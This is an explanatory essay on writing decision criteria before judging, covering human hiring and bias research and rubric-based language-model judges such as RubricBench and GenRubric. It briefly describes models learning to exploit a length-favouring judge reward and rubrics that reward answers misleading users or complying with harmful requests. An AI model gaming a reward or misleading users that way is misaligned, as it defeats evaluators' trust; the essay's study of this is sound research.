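# Writing Out Decision Criteria Before Judging: Evidence from People and Language Models

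## What it means to write criteria down before judging

A person judging a job applicant, an essay or a company for sale can consider all the information and form a verdict in their head. Or they can write down their criteria first, score the case on each one and derive the verdict from the scores. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, largely in hiring, admissions and clinical diagnosis. AI developers now face the same choice because they routinely use one language model to grade another's output.

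### One decision, made twice

Suppose a company has two applicants left for a middle-management post. Both have taken a cognitive ability test, completed a personality questionnaire that scores conscientiousness, supplied biographical data about their past experience, and been interviewed. The manager reads the files, thinks back to the interviews, and rates their overall impression of applicant A at 3.5 out of 5 and of applicant B at 2, so A gets the job.

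This is holistic judgment, a verdict formed in the head from all the information at once. Older literature calls it clinical judgment. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) invented these two applicants and their scores for *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*. They count a verdict as holistic even when the judge can explain it, as long as the judge weighed the information in their head.

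Now let the same manager decide in four steps.

1. Choose the criteria. A criterion is one stated consideration on which to judge a case. The manager picks four: the ability test, conscientiousness, biographical data and the interview.
2. Fix them before seeing the case. The manager commits to the list, the scales and the weights before opening either file.
3. Score each criterion separately. Each applicant gets a number from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and a charming interview should not leak into the score for conscientiousness.
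4. Combine the scores. A fixed rule turns the four numbers into one. This is mechanical combination, which other authors call actuarial or statistical prediction.

| Applicant | Ability test | Conscientiousness | Biographical data | Interview | Plain sum | Sum with test and interview doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 20.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 19.5 |

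With a plain sum, B wins by half a point and gets the job. If the manager had decided that the test and the interview matter most and counted them double, A would win by a full point. Only later performance on the job could show which weighting is better, and the company will observe that for at most one of the two candidates.

The second step matters more here than it might seem. A manager who liked A after the interviews but had not committed to any weights could look at the plain sum, decide that interviews deserve double weight, and end up with a formula that favors A.

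The outcome in this example is job performance, the result the judgment should predict. Meijer and colleagues want the decision maker to name the outcome first, because doing the work well and being a friendly colleague are different outcomes and may call for different information. Confusingly, they call the outcome "the criterion", as psychologists have long done.

### Using some of the steps

Only the first step is indispensable, since nobody can fix, score or combine criteria that do not exist. Beyond that, judges pick and choose.

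A structured interview usually takes the first three steps. In the most structured kind that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) describes in *Structured Interviews*, interviewers ask every applicant the same preset questions and score the answers against proficiency benchmarks. Panel members rate each applicant individually, then discuss any large disagreements without using a formula.

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony apply the same design to board decisions but deliberately omit the fourth step. When a board considers buying another company, its members rate each aspect of the deal only on the evidence for that aspect. They hold back general comments until all the ratings are displayed, then discuss the deal as a whole and vote. The three advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because a formula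 leaves no room for intuition about how the criteria interact. They expect intuition to work better when people use it last, after rating each aspect.

The checklists that pilots and surgical teams use need only the first two steps. Someone chose the items long beforehand, and the team confirms each one without rating how well it was done or adding up a score.

A prediction formula can omit a different step, scoring by a judge. An insurer that prices a policy from the driver's age and past claims needs a list of criteria and a rule for combining them, but no judge has to score anything, because the data are already numbers. Meijer and colleagues maintain that holistic and mechanical judgment differ only in how the judge combines the information, so a formula can also include human impressions, such as an interviewer's subjective rating. The Apgar score for newborn babies works this way and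 uses all four steps. A clinician gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and adds them up.

### Language models as judges

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots run on such models. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to work from.

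A model judge is a language model prompted to score a piece of work, often another model's answer, or to pick the better of two. The common name is LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic setup as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes the work x and any other material C and returns a verdict ŷ. Writing criteria for a model judge changes C but leaves x and the model the same.

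The criteria usually take the form of a rubric, a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, with or without scales and weights. The word comes from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, list four requirements for a rubric for language models. Its criteria should be in plain words, they should be explicitly related to one another, each should be an independent unit, and a second evaluator should be able to check each one and get the same result.

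Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide a judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately. An atomic criterion is smaller, a single yes-or-no check. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund. A model judge checks whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration and whether it explained the resolution clearly. Ordinary software checks the records to see whether the refund went through.

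Rubric prompts include more or fewer of the four steps depending on who wrote the rubric and how. People may write it, or the model judge may write its own before judging, called a self-generated rubric. If the model judge writes the rubric after the answers are in its prompt, the criteria are explicit but not fixed in advance. If the prompt then asks for one overall mark, the judge still combines the criteria holistically, however detailed the rubric is. At the other extreme, a developer can run a separate model judge on each criterion and add up the scores in code.

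| Procedure | Criteria chosen | Fixed in advance | Scored separately | Combined by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Checklist | Yes | Yes | No, only confirmed | No |
| Prediction formula | Yes | Yes | No need | Yes |
| Rubric prompt | Yes | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

Rubrics are easy to confuse with chain-of-thought, which is text that a model writes on the way to its answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes the paper that popularised the term, which defined it as "intermediate natural language reasoning steps" but left open whether the network is "actually reasoning". For judging, the order of the text matters more than whether the model is reasoning. A language model writes piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything before it, so its reasons can change its verdict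 only if it writes them first.

A chain of thought is reasoning about one case, whereas a rubric can be applied to every case of the same kind. A model judge may use either without the other. Many current models write a chain of thought by default, which complicates comparisons, because a judge "without criteria" may still have written several paragraphs before its verdict, including some about criteria.

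Developers use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive and simple automatic checks fail on open-ended work. In evaluation, model judges compare models or check whether a new version has become worse at something. In training, their scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards outputs that earn higher scores. Model judges also filter machine-made training data (You et al.). *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) covers systems that use a judge while answering, either to pick the highest-rated of several answers or to critique an answer so the system can revise it.

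The same flaw does more harm in some of these uses than in others. A model judge that favors long answers will misrank a few models in a test, but if developers use its scores as the reward in training, the next model learns to write long answers.

### Validity, chance and consistency

Validity is how closely judgments match the outcome or reference they should match. When both are numbers, the usual measure is the correlation, written r. For example, the company could compare the manager's ratings of fifty people it hired with their performance a year later. To calculate r, it would multiply each person's difference from the average rating by their difference from the average performance, average these products, and divide by both standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings and the performance scores spread. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. At 1, performance rises with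 the ratings in a perfect straight line. At 0 there is no straight-line trend, and below 0 higher ratings tend to go with lower performance.

Correlations are hard to interpret. Many authors square them to get the "variance explained", which turns a correlation of 0.40 into 16% and makes it sound negligible. *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics* describes how critics of the SAT, the American college admissions test, dismissed it because it added only 5.4% of explained variance beyond school grades, while others used the same evidence to defend it.

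A correlation is easier to picture as a probability. *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* converts a correlation of 0.40 between the heights of fathers and sons into a 63.1% chance that a father of above-average height has a son of above-average height. If two quantities jointly follow a normal bell curve, the formula is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. It also gives the chance that the higher-rated of two randomly picked applicants turns out to be the better performer. That chance is about 56% for a correlation of 0.20, about 70% for 0.60, and exactly 50% for zero.

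Model judges often choose between two answers, and the measure of their validity is then the share of pairs on which they agree with human readers' preferences. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement on average, so a judge with 60% agreement is ten points above chance, and one with 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The score a judge can get without reading the answers depends on the format. If the judge can pick either answer or declare a tie, a random guess is right a third of the time. On a yes-or-no criterion that nine in ten answers satisfy, a judge who always says yes scores 90%. The highest achievable score can also vary, because no judge can agree with every expert when the experts disagree about which answer is better.

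Consistency is the degree to which a judge treats like cases alike, whether or not the judgments are right. A manager who gives every tall applicant a 5 is consistent, but the scores may have no validity.

*CDRRM* (2026) lists three known problems with model judges: they react to the order of the answers, they react to length, and they can give different verdicts on the same work. Order effects and changing verdicts are failures of consistency, which anyone can detect by swapping the answers or running the judge twice. A preference for length is harder to detect because the judge may apply it consistently, in which case only comparison with an outside reference reveals it. Kahneman and colleagues similarly distinguish bias in human judgment from "noise", their word for random error.

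Consistency limits validity but does not guarantee it. On the standard assumption that a judge's errors are random, the correlation between the judge's ratings and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two rounds of ratings of the same cases. If the two rounds correlate at 0.49, the ceiling is 0.70. Better consistency raises this ceiling, but a fixed rubric with the wrong criteria will produce the same mistakes every time. A study that reports only higher agreement between judges would not show whether the rubric had the right criteria.

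### What the evidence has to answer

There are three questions to put to the evidence: when writing criteria out helps, when it hurts, and who gains most.

A fair test of written criteria compares judges who use them with similar judges who decide the same cases holistically. Even then, it can be hard to tell which step made a difference. An experiment that gives people a rubric, a rating scale and a formula all at once measures only their combined effect.

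Writing criteria down first can also make judgments worse. The list may leave out the most important criterion, and a judge who has to state reasons may favour those that are easy to state.

Written criteria could help weaker judges, such as novices and smaller models, either more or less than stronger ones. A popular claim is that weaker judges gain most because they have the most room to improve. But a weak judge who has to choose the criteria may choose badly, and one who is given good criteria still has to score the case on each of them.

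## Choosing the criteria, and what gets left out

Writing criteria down before judging requires thinking of them first, and people are bad at this even when the decision is their own and they have a week to consider it.

### What people forget to list

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. The students then saw a master list of 28 considerations, ticked every one that was relevant to them, and matched their own list against their ticks. Any ticked consideration without a match counted as missed. The researchers call these considerations objectives, but they serve as criteria in a choice between schools.

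They ran the experiment three times, with small changes to the design and the master list.

| Decision | People | Criteria ticked as relevant | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, weekend executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students missed about half of their own criteria each time, and many of these were important. In the first experiment, 71% left out at least one of their own top five, and 10% left out the most important one. The executive students ranked their criteria a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. By that ranking, 35% had missed their most important criterion.

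The internship students were in the middle of deciding. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, and they still missed more than half of the criteria. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the criteria they had missed at 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed at 7.4.

The students did not rate every item highly just because it sounded sensible. An invented item about mentoring other employees, which the researchers added to the final rating task, averaged only 2.9. The matching was also generous, which hides omissions. One student counted a wish for multicultural coworkers as a match for "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". As Bond and colleagues concede, the experiments do not show that anyone went on to choose a worse school or internship.

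The same thing happened in a real company. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed 12 executives about what Seagate's new software business should achieve. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and staff. The executives could revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14 of them, and only one named more than half. When Keeney presented the combined list, the group agreed that it described what the company wanted.

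In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for the causes. They sorted each of the earlier master lists into four categories and found that people tend to stay within a category once they have started on it. In one data set, students listed 2.6 criteria in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the one they covered worst, where an even spread would have produced 1.8 and 1.4. They missed criteria even in their best category, so they had stopped too early as well as thought too narrowly.

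Stopping too early is fairly easy to fix. In an experiment with 295 MBA students, the average first list had 6.4 criteria. Students asked only to review their list added an average of 0.55. Others first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, and that the missing ones matter just as much. These students added 2.8, or 4.9 if they were also told to find at least nine more. The additions were as important to the students as the criteria on their first lists.

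Students who started with four sample criteria missed more criteria (10.8) than students who started with a blank page (7.9). The researchers suspect that the samples anchored them. They advise writing a list alone, trying to double it, pooling it with other people's lists, and consulting a ready-made list only at the end.

Employers who fill the same kind of job repeatedly have a more systematic method, called job analysis. An analyst watches people do the job, or interviews them and their supervisors, and lists the tasks. Experienced staff then say how important each task is and what knowledge, skills and traits it takes. Those needed for the important tasks become the criteria, and the employer bases the interview questions and scoring benchmarks on them. For the middle-management post described earlier, an analysis might show that the new manager will spend most of the week settling disputes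 between departments, which none of the four criteria measures directly. Job analysis uses several people's knowledge and covers the job task by task, so it should reduce both narrow thinking and stopping early, although these experiments did not test it.

### How a model judge writes its own rubric

A model judge that writes its own rubric usually has much less to go on than a job analyst. It gets the user's request and nothing else. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, print a typical pair of prompts, which work like this:

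1. The first prompt contains the request but neither of the answers. It tells the model to break the request into separate requirements, including ones the user only implied and things the answer should avoid.
2. The model turns each requirement into a yes-or-no check and sorts the checks by importance, from hard constraints down to optional points of style. The prompt includes a worked example, a request for five bullet points on the benefits of hydration with no brand names. One check asks whether there are exactly five points, and another whether the answer avoids naming any brand of water.
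3. A second prompt adds the checklist and the two answers. The model marks each answer as meeting or failing each check and gives a brief reason.
4. The model writes an overall justification based on the checklist and names the better answer.

This procedure fixes the criteria before the model sees the answers and scores them separately, but it has no formula for combining them.

Stated requirements are easy to turn into checks, but unstated ones are harder. Someone who wants blockchain explained to their grandparents needs an explanation without jargon, even if they don't ask for that. A walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest stops, even if the user doesn't mention them. If a model misses such a requirement in the first step, it will have no check for it in the third.

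### RubricBench: the same judge with different rubrics

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure how much this matters. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections in which people had already marked the better answer. About a third of the pairs are general chat, roughly a quarter each are coding and science, and the rest are instruction-following and safety.

The researchers deliberately kept pairs that were hard to judge. A pair qualified if the request combined several requirements, if the reasoning behind an answer contained errors that its conclusion could hide, or if the worse answer looked better on the surface, meaning it was at least one and a half times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. A judge that goes by appearances should therefore do badly, and some do worse than chance.

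Each request also has a human-written rubric, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the request alone, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping what the two agreed on.

In the main experiment, a model judge decides without a rubric, with a rubric it writes first, or with a human-written one, and everything else stays the same. (The researchers describe the first condition as a verdict without intermediate reasoning, but the prompt they print includes an instruction to reason first.) Gemini-3-Flash, for example, picked the better answer in 56.4% of pairs without a rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with the human one. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with self-generated ones, and about 27 points higher for most.

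So these models were far better at applying good criteria than at coming up with them. A small check with human judges also suggests that the models' criteria were weaker. On 100 of the pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's rubrics made people's judgments worse or just failed to improve them.

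The researchers then compared the criteria themselves, using five published methods for generating rubrics.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria matching no human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26% | 74% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35% | 54% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40% | 76% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 48% | 73% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 54% | 69% |

CheckEval recovered the most, and it is also the method that starts from high-level criteria chosen by people.

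The last column overstates how bad these criteria are. Zhang and colleagues call them hallucinations, but a criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human one, so a sensible check that the annotators left out, or a vaguer version of one they included, would not match. In a separate analysis, a language model rated how necessary each criterion was to the request and gave the lowest rating to 18% of the machine-written criteria and 10% of the human ones. Most of the unmatched criteria are probably reasonable checks that do not decide which answer is better.

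The 26 to 54% recovered here is not directly comparable with the finding that students listed about half of their own criteria, because the students were measured against a list they had approved themselves and the models against a list by somebody else. The human rubrics were also the work of three people, while a self-generated rubric is normally a single draft.

Sampling more rubrics did not help, though. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many it sampled. Asking a model to refine its rubric changed accuracy by a point or less in either direction. But with only two randomly chosen human criteria per request, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%.

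This is the opposite of what happened with the students, who found important criteria when they had to look for more. This may be because the students already knew what they wanted and only had to remember it. A model that has misread a request will probably misread it in the next draft too.

### When a bad rubric reverses the verdict

One request in RubricBench is for a generic Java program that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and can "handle all the cases". SQL is the standard language for querying databases made of tables, while MongoDB stores data as documents and has its own query language. The annotators considered it unrealistic for a converter to handle every possible query, so a good answer has to tell the user that.

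The rubric has three criteria. The answer must acknowledge that covering all cases is not realistic, state which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and contain working logic for the supported ones.

The machine-written rubric was based on a literal reading of the request. It required specific software libraries that the user had not mentioned and a specific programming pattern, and it made "all cases" a requirement.

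Answer A presents a partial converter as a complete one. Answer B explains that a complete converter is infeasible and offers one for a limited set of queries. Under the human rubric, B wins because A misleads the user about what it covers. A wins under the machine-written rubric, since it passes the implementation checks and B fails for being incomplete. The judge can therefore apply every check correctly and still pick the wrong answer, in this case because B was honest about its limits.

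Another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The machine-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors an answer that assumes 3% and calculates the savings.

The same mistake has worse consequences when the request is harmful. If someone asks for sexualized content about a real person, a judge using a checklist built from the request will reward an answer for supplying the details and penalize a refusal. Judges using rubrics they had generated themselves were right on only 25 to 39% of the safety pairs, compared with about 90% when they used human-written rubrics.

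In all these cases, something is wrong with the request. A method that breaks a request into requirements assumes that the user should get what they asked for.

### Agreement across models

RubricBench compares machine-written criteria with human ones. Another test is whether different models reach the same scores using the same machine-written criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) run a version of this test called GER-Eval. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, write rubrics for four kinds of text: chatbot dialogue, answers to instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. Each rubric covers a whole kind of text instead of a single request.

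At this level the models looked much better at choosing criteria. They typically wrote five to seven per task, and for most tasks more than half matched something in the human rubric. But the human rubrics in these data sets consist of broad qualities such as coherence, fluency and relevance, which any model can name. It is much harder to work out that a particular request for Java code is impossible to satisfy.

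Siro and colleagues then gave rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama to the other models. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all judges give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. For dialogue, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on Llama's criteria, and ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth on GPT-4o's criteria. For biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 on every criterion, whichever model had written the rubric.

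In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues conclude from this that developers should not write a rubric with one model and apply it with all the others. That seems too strong for dialogue, where sharing a rubric worked reasonably well. For biomedical summaries, the rubrics may not have been the problem. Even when the models used the human rubric, their scores hardly correlated with human scores, at −0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue. Replacing the machine's criteria with human ones fixed the judges' poor performance in RubricBench but not on these summaries.

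The results probably differ because RubricBench's criteria specify exactly what to look for. "Coherence" leaves the judge to work out what makes a paper coherent, which is hard to do if it cannot follow a biomedical paper. The models in the biomedical experiment are also old, and newer ones may know the material better.

### Three ways to get better criteria

If models do not know which criteria matter, one remedy is to show them what experts wrote for similar cases. Dhole (2026) tried this in *RubricRAG*, using HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. For each new question, the system found the 20 most similar questions in the collection and added their physician-written rubrics to the prompt.

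To test whether this helped, Dhole scored the same answers with the generated rubric and with the physicians' rubric for that question. With no examples, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures how similarly they ordered the answers, was 0.43. It rose to 0.47 with 20 random examples and to 0.55 with the 20 most similar ones. The share of the physicians' criteria that the generated rubric missed, according to an automatic measure of similarity, fell from 56% to 41%.

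In one question, a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. Without examples, the model wrote ten short, mostly general criteria, such as recommending transfer and not downplaying the urgency. With the physicians' rubrics for similar cases, it added practical points, such as preparing for transport and monitoring mother and baby in the meantime. It also wrote one criterion that rewarded urging a transfer and another that penalized failing to urge it, so a formula that adds up the points would count the same thing twice.

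The examples that helped here differed from those that made the business students do worse. The students were given four items from the list they were trying to produce, while the model was given complete expert rubrics for other questions, which showed it how specific a medical criterion should be. The retrieval system also did better when the model wrote the rubric directly (0.55) than when it reasoned first (0.50).

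A more ambitious approach is to learn criteria from people's verdicts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Support Vector Rubrics* that self-generated rubrics describe good answers when they should distinguish between similar ones. For example, asking whether an answer is clear does not help anyone choose between two clear answers.

Their system starts with about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that separate the preferred answer from the other. The system merges duplicates into a shared bank, then learns a weight for each criterion and which requests it applies to. For the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly right, it has a model write even more tempting bad answers, then looks for new criteria that separate these from the preferred answers. The name comes from support vector machines, a classification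 method in which the cases closest to the dividing line determine its position.

To judge a new request, the system picks six criteria from the bank before it looks at the answers. It then computes

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

where x is the request and a and b are the two answers. The term zᵢ records which answer the model judge prefers on criterion i and how clearly, wᵢ is the general weight of that criterion, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to this request. If F is positive, answer a wins.

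On RubricBench, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with criteria from the bank and 83.1% with the human rubrics. Using the bank's criteria therefore reduced the gap with human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3.

A large caveat is that some of the improvement may come from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators like, because the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which RubricBench also draws on. Sun and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of training examples that shared long runs of words with the test, but the rest still reflect the same kinds of requests and the same annotators' tastes. Even so, the judge model did not change, which strengthens the case that the criteria had been limiting its performance. The method still depends on people, since it replaces a few thousand written criteria with tens of thousands of human choices.

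One strong judge in their tests, GPT-5.4, gained nothing from writing its own rubric. It scored 61.1% without one and 60.3% with one. It improved on chat and instruction-following but lost four to five points each on science, code and safety. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that a poor generated rubric may be worse than no rubric, and that seems to have happened in those three areas.

The third approach tries to avoid human judgments in its main training stage. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write eight rubrics for the same question, then one answer to fit each rubric. Every answer is scored under all eight rubrics. A rubric earns a high reward if its answer also scores well under the other seven, because a rubric that leaves out something important should lead to an answer that scores poorly under the others. Smaller rewards favor criteria that separate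 the answers and do not duplicate each other.

The researchers tested the trained model on 700 questions with expert-written rubrics in health, finance, law and research. They ranked eight models' answers to each question, once with the expert's rubric and once with the trained model's, and compared the rankings. The 14-billion-parameter version reached a rank correlation of 0.46. GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model, reached 0.43, and the untrained base model reached 0.16. About three quarters of the improvement over the base model came from an earlier training stage, in which the model learned from some 200,000 ready-made rubrics.

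A correlation of 0.46 is still far from agreement with the experts. It dropped to 0.33 in fields absent from the training data, and to 0.18 when the comparison covered only the three best answers to each question. The reward also can't detect an error that all eight rubrics share. If they all contained the false assumption that a program can convert every SQL query, they would agree with each other and receive the full reward.

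### General or case-specific criteria

An employer can judge every applicant for a job by the same criteria, but a model judge may have to assess a poem, an answer to a tax question and a Java program in quick succession. The developer can give it either a few general criteria that fit every request or a new rubric for each one. Having experts write a rubric for every request is slow and expensive.

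Dhole compared the options on HealthBench, using three sets of criteria that physicians had written or approved, each at a different level of detail. The most general set had five qualities, including accuracy, completeness and communication. The middle set had 37 criteria, each shared by many similar questions, and the most detailed set had separate criteria for every question. Several Qwen models then had to tell a physician's answer from a bad one.

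The question-specific criteria worked best throughout, and the middle set also beat judging without a rubric. Dhole does not report the same advantage for the five general qualities. The judges often decided that both answers met a general criterion, which produced a tie.

The way Dhole made the bad answers probably exaggerates the difference, because real bad answers are usually at least about the right question. A language model wrote Dhole's bad answers to satisfy the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer can be fluent, careful and complete while addressing the wrong problem, which a judge using general criteria will have trouble spotting but one using question-specific criteria will almost always notice.

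Work by Sun and colleagues suggests that criteria do not have to be written from scratch for each case. For each request, their system selects six criteria from a shared bank and sometimes rewords them to fit. On chat, coding and science questions, it scored within about three points of rubrics that people had written for each request, and on chat it scored slightly higher. Whether a criterion can separate the answers being judged seems to matter more than whether someone wrote it for them.

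Safety was the exception, with the shared criteria reaching 83.8% and the individually written ones 92.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to rare distinctions, such as exactly when to refuse a request.

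## Fixing the criteria before seeing the case

A judge with a complete and sensible list of criteria can still change how much each criterion counts after meeting the candidates. The manager in the earlier hiring example could pick weights that favored applicant A and honestly believe that the choice followed from the numbers.

A single decision can't show whether the manager bent the criteria, because everything the manager says to defend it is true. Candidate A did interview well, and interviews do matter. To detect bending, an experimenter has to attach the same credentials to different people and see whether the weight given to those credentials changes.

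### The police chief experiments

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess applicants for police chief. Some were streetwise and tough but had little formal education, while others were well educated but had spent little time on the street. The researchers varied whether each description belonged to a man or a woman.

People rated education as more important for a police chief when the educated applicant was a man, but not when the educated applicant was a woman. Yet they saw men and women with the same description as having the same strengths and weaknesses, so they had changed their minds about what the job required rather than misread the credentials. People who shifted the criteria in men's favor also considered themselves more objective, so asking judges whether they have been fair is probably a poor safeguard.

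The third experiment, with 117 people, tested a remedy. Some participants had to commit to their hiring criteria before they learned whether the applicant was a man or a woman, and others made no such commitment. The male participants gave these ratings:

| Male participants | Rating of the man | Rating of the woman | Man's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
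| Commitment first | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

When raters committed to the criteria beforehand, they rated the man about one point lower and the woman about three quarters of a point higher, which eliminated the men's preference.

The statistical evidence for this is weak. The main test, a three-way interaction with a p-value of .04, was whether commitment changed the gap between male and female applicants by a different amount for male participants than for female ones. Measuring such an interaction takes a lot of data, and splitting 117 people evenly would leave only about 29 in each combination of participant's gender and commitment. A p-value of .04 implies a 95% confidence interval from about a twentieth of the observed effect to nearly double it. Even if the true effect were as large as the observed one, a repeat with the same number of people would be statistically significant only slightly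 more than half the time.

### A replication that went the other way

Fifteen years later, Uhlmann took part in a larger test of the hiring results. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) combined materials from the first 2005 experiment with some from a 2007 follow-up. In that follow-up, Uhlmann and Cohen had made some participants feel objective before they judged.

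This time men favored female applicants very slightly, by 0.128 standard deviations, and the preference was larger among men who had been made to feel objective. Women showed almost no preference in the main comparison (0.018 standard deviations in favor of male applicants). Participants as a whole did not shift the hiring criteria towards either gender, but those who considered themselves highly objective shifted them in favor of women, the reverse of the original finding.

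Few scientists predicted this. Of the 194 who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. Their average forecast was a preference for men of 0.357 standard deviations.

Tierney and colleagues found some support for two explanations. People who had taken part in similar studies tended to favor women, perhaps because they guessed the purpose and did not want to look sexist. People who strongly rejected sexist beliefs also tended to favor women. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because it was the men who favored female applicants, and men are more likely than women to say they fear appearing sexist but less likely to support feminism.

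The replication had no condition in which people committed to criteria first, so it did not test whether the remedy works. But if men no longer prefer male applicants for police chief, as its results suggest, the remedy has much less bias to correct, at least in experiments like this one.

One advantage of fixing the criteria in advance is that an employer does not need to know which group the evaluators favor. Correcting for bias directly, for example by adding points for one group, requires that knowledge, and about 95% of the forecasters got it wrong for male evaluators.

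### Judging evidence about child care

Better evidence for commitment comes from a different kind of judgment. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) had people evaluate studies that compared day care with care at home. Some were parents and others expected to become parents. The studies used either random assignment, in which chance decides which children go to day care, or statistical matching, in which researchers compare children in day care with similar children who stay at home.

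Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned what the studies had found. Method plays the role here that education did in the police chief experiments, because people can give either standard more or less weight once they know whom it helps.

Participants who had not committed rejected the methods and findings of studies that contradicted their beliefs about child care. Among those who had committed, Ebersole found no relation between prior beliefs and ratings of the evidence. The participants who had committed also changed their beliefs more in response to the studies.

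This is stronger support than the 2005 experiment because the sample was large and Ebersole had preregistered the prediction, or recorded it publicly before analyzing the data. But the participants were judging research methods, so the result applies to judging job applicants only if people bend their standards in the same way for both.

A simpler experiment in the same dissertation shows how knowing the result changes what people report. Participants took a difficult anagram test and reported how well they expected to do, either before or after taking it. Predictions reported afterwards were closer to the actual scores. People who predicted beforehand revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Ebersole checked whether they had misremembered their earlier opinion, and that did not seem to be the reason.

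#### Beliefs or wishes

People might bend their standards towards what they want to be true or towards what they already believe. The two usually coincide, but some parents who use day care believe that home care is better for children, so they have reason to hope they are wrong.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2011, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross found that such people preferred whichever method made day care look harmless, so their judgments followed their hopes rather than their beliefs. Tierney and colleagues found the opposite when they reanalyzed Ebersole's much larger data set. Parents already living with their choice were no more biased than people who were only planning one. Committing to criteria in advance reduced the influence of beliefs, while wishes had no influence to begin with. Tierney and colleagues planned this analysis after Ebersole had collected the data, so it deserves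 a little less confidence than the main result.

A hiring manager can therefore change the criteria to fit a preferred applicant without being self-serving. A manager who sincerely thinks A is the stronger applicant may conclude that any scoring system that ranks B higher must have the wrong weights.

That reasoning can be sound. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs 20 kilograms, it is sensible to conclude that the scale is broken. Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that judging new evidence in the light of prior beliefs can be rational for the same reason. A judge who commits to a method in advance can't treat an absurd result as evidence that the method was bad. But people question the method only when they dislike the result. One check is to ask whether the same method would have seemed acceptable if it had produced the opposite result.

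#### The same problem in research

Scientists have this problem too, and they preregister their studies to guard against it. A researcher can measure an outcome in several ways and publish the version that gives the strongest result. Tierney and colleagues describe this as common in management research, along with inventing hypotheses after the results are known. A preregistered plan fixes the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. In a registered report, other scientists review the plan before anyone collects data, so the result cannot sway them either.

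Another solution is to hide information that might lead the judge to change the criteria. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, reports that this reduces political bias in judging research. An employer can similarly remove names from applications. But blinding only hides what someone thought to hide, and the judge eventually has to look at the case.

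### Criteria that only the cases reveal

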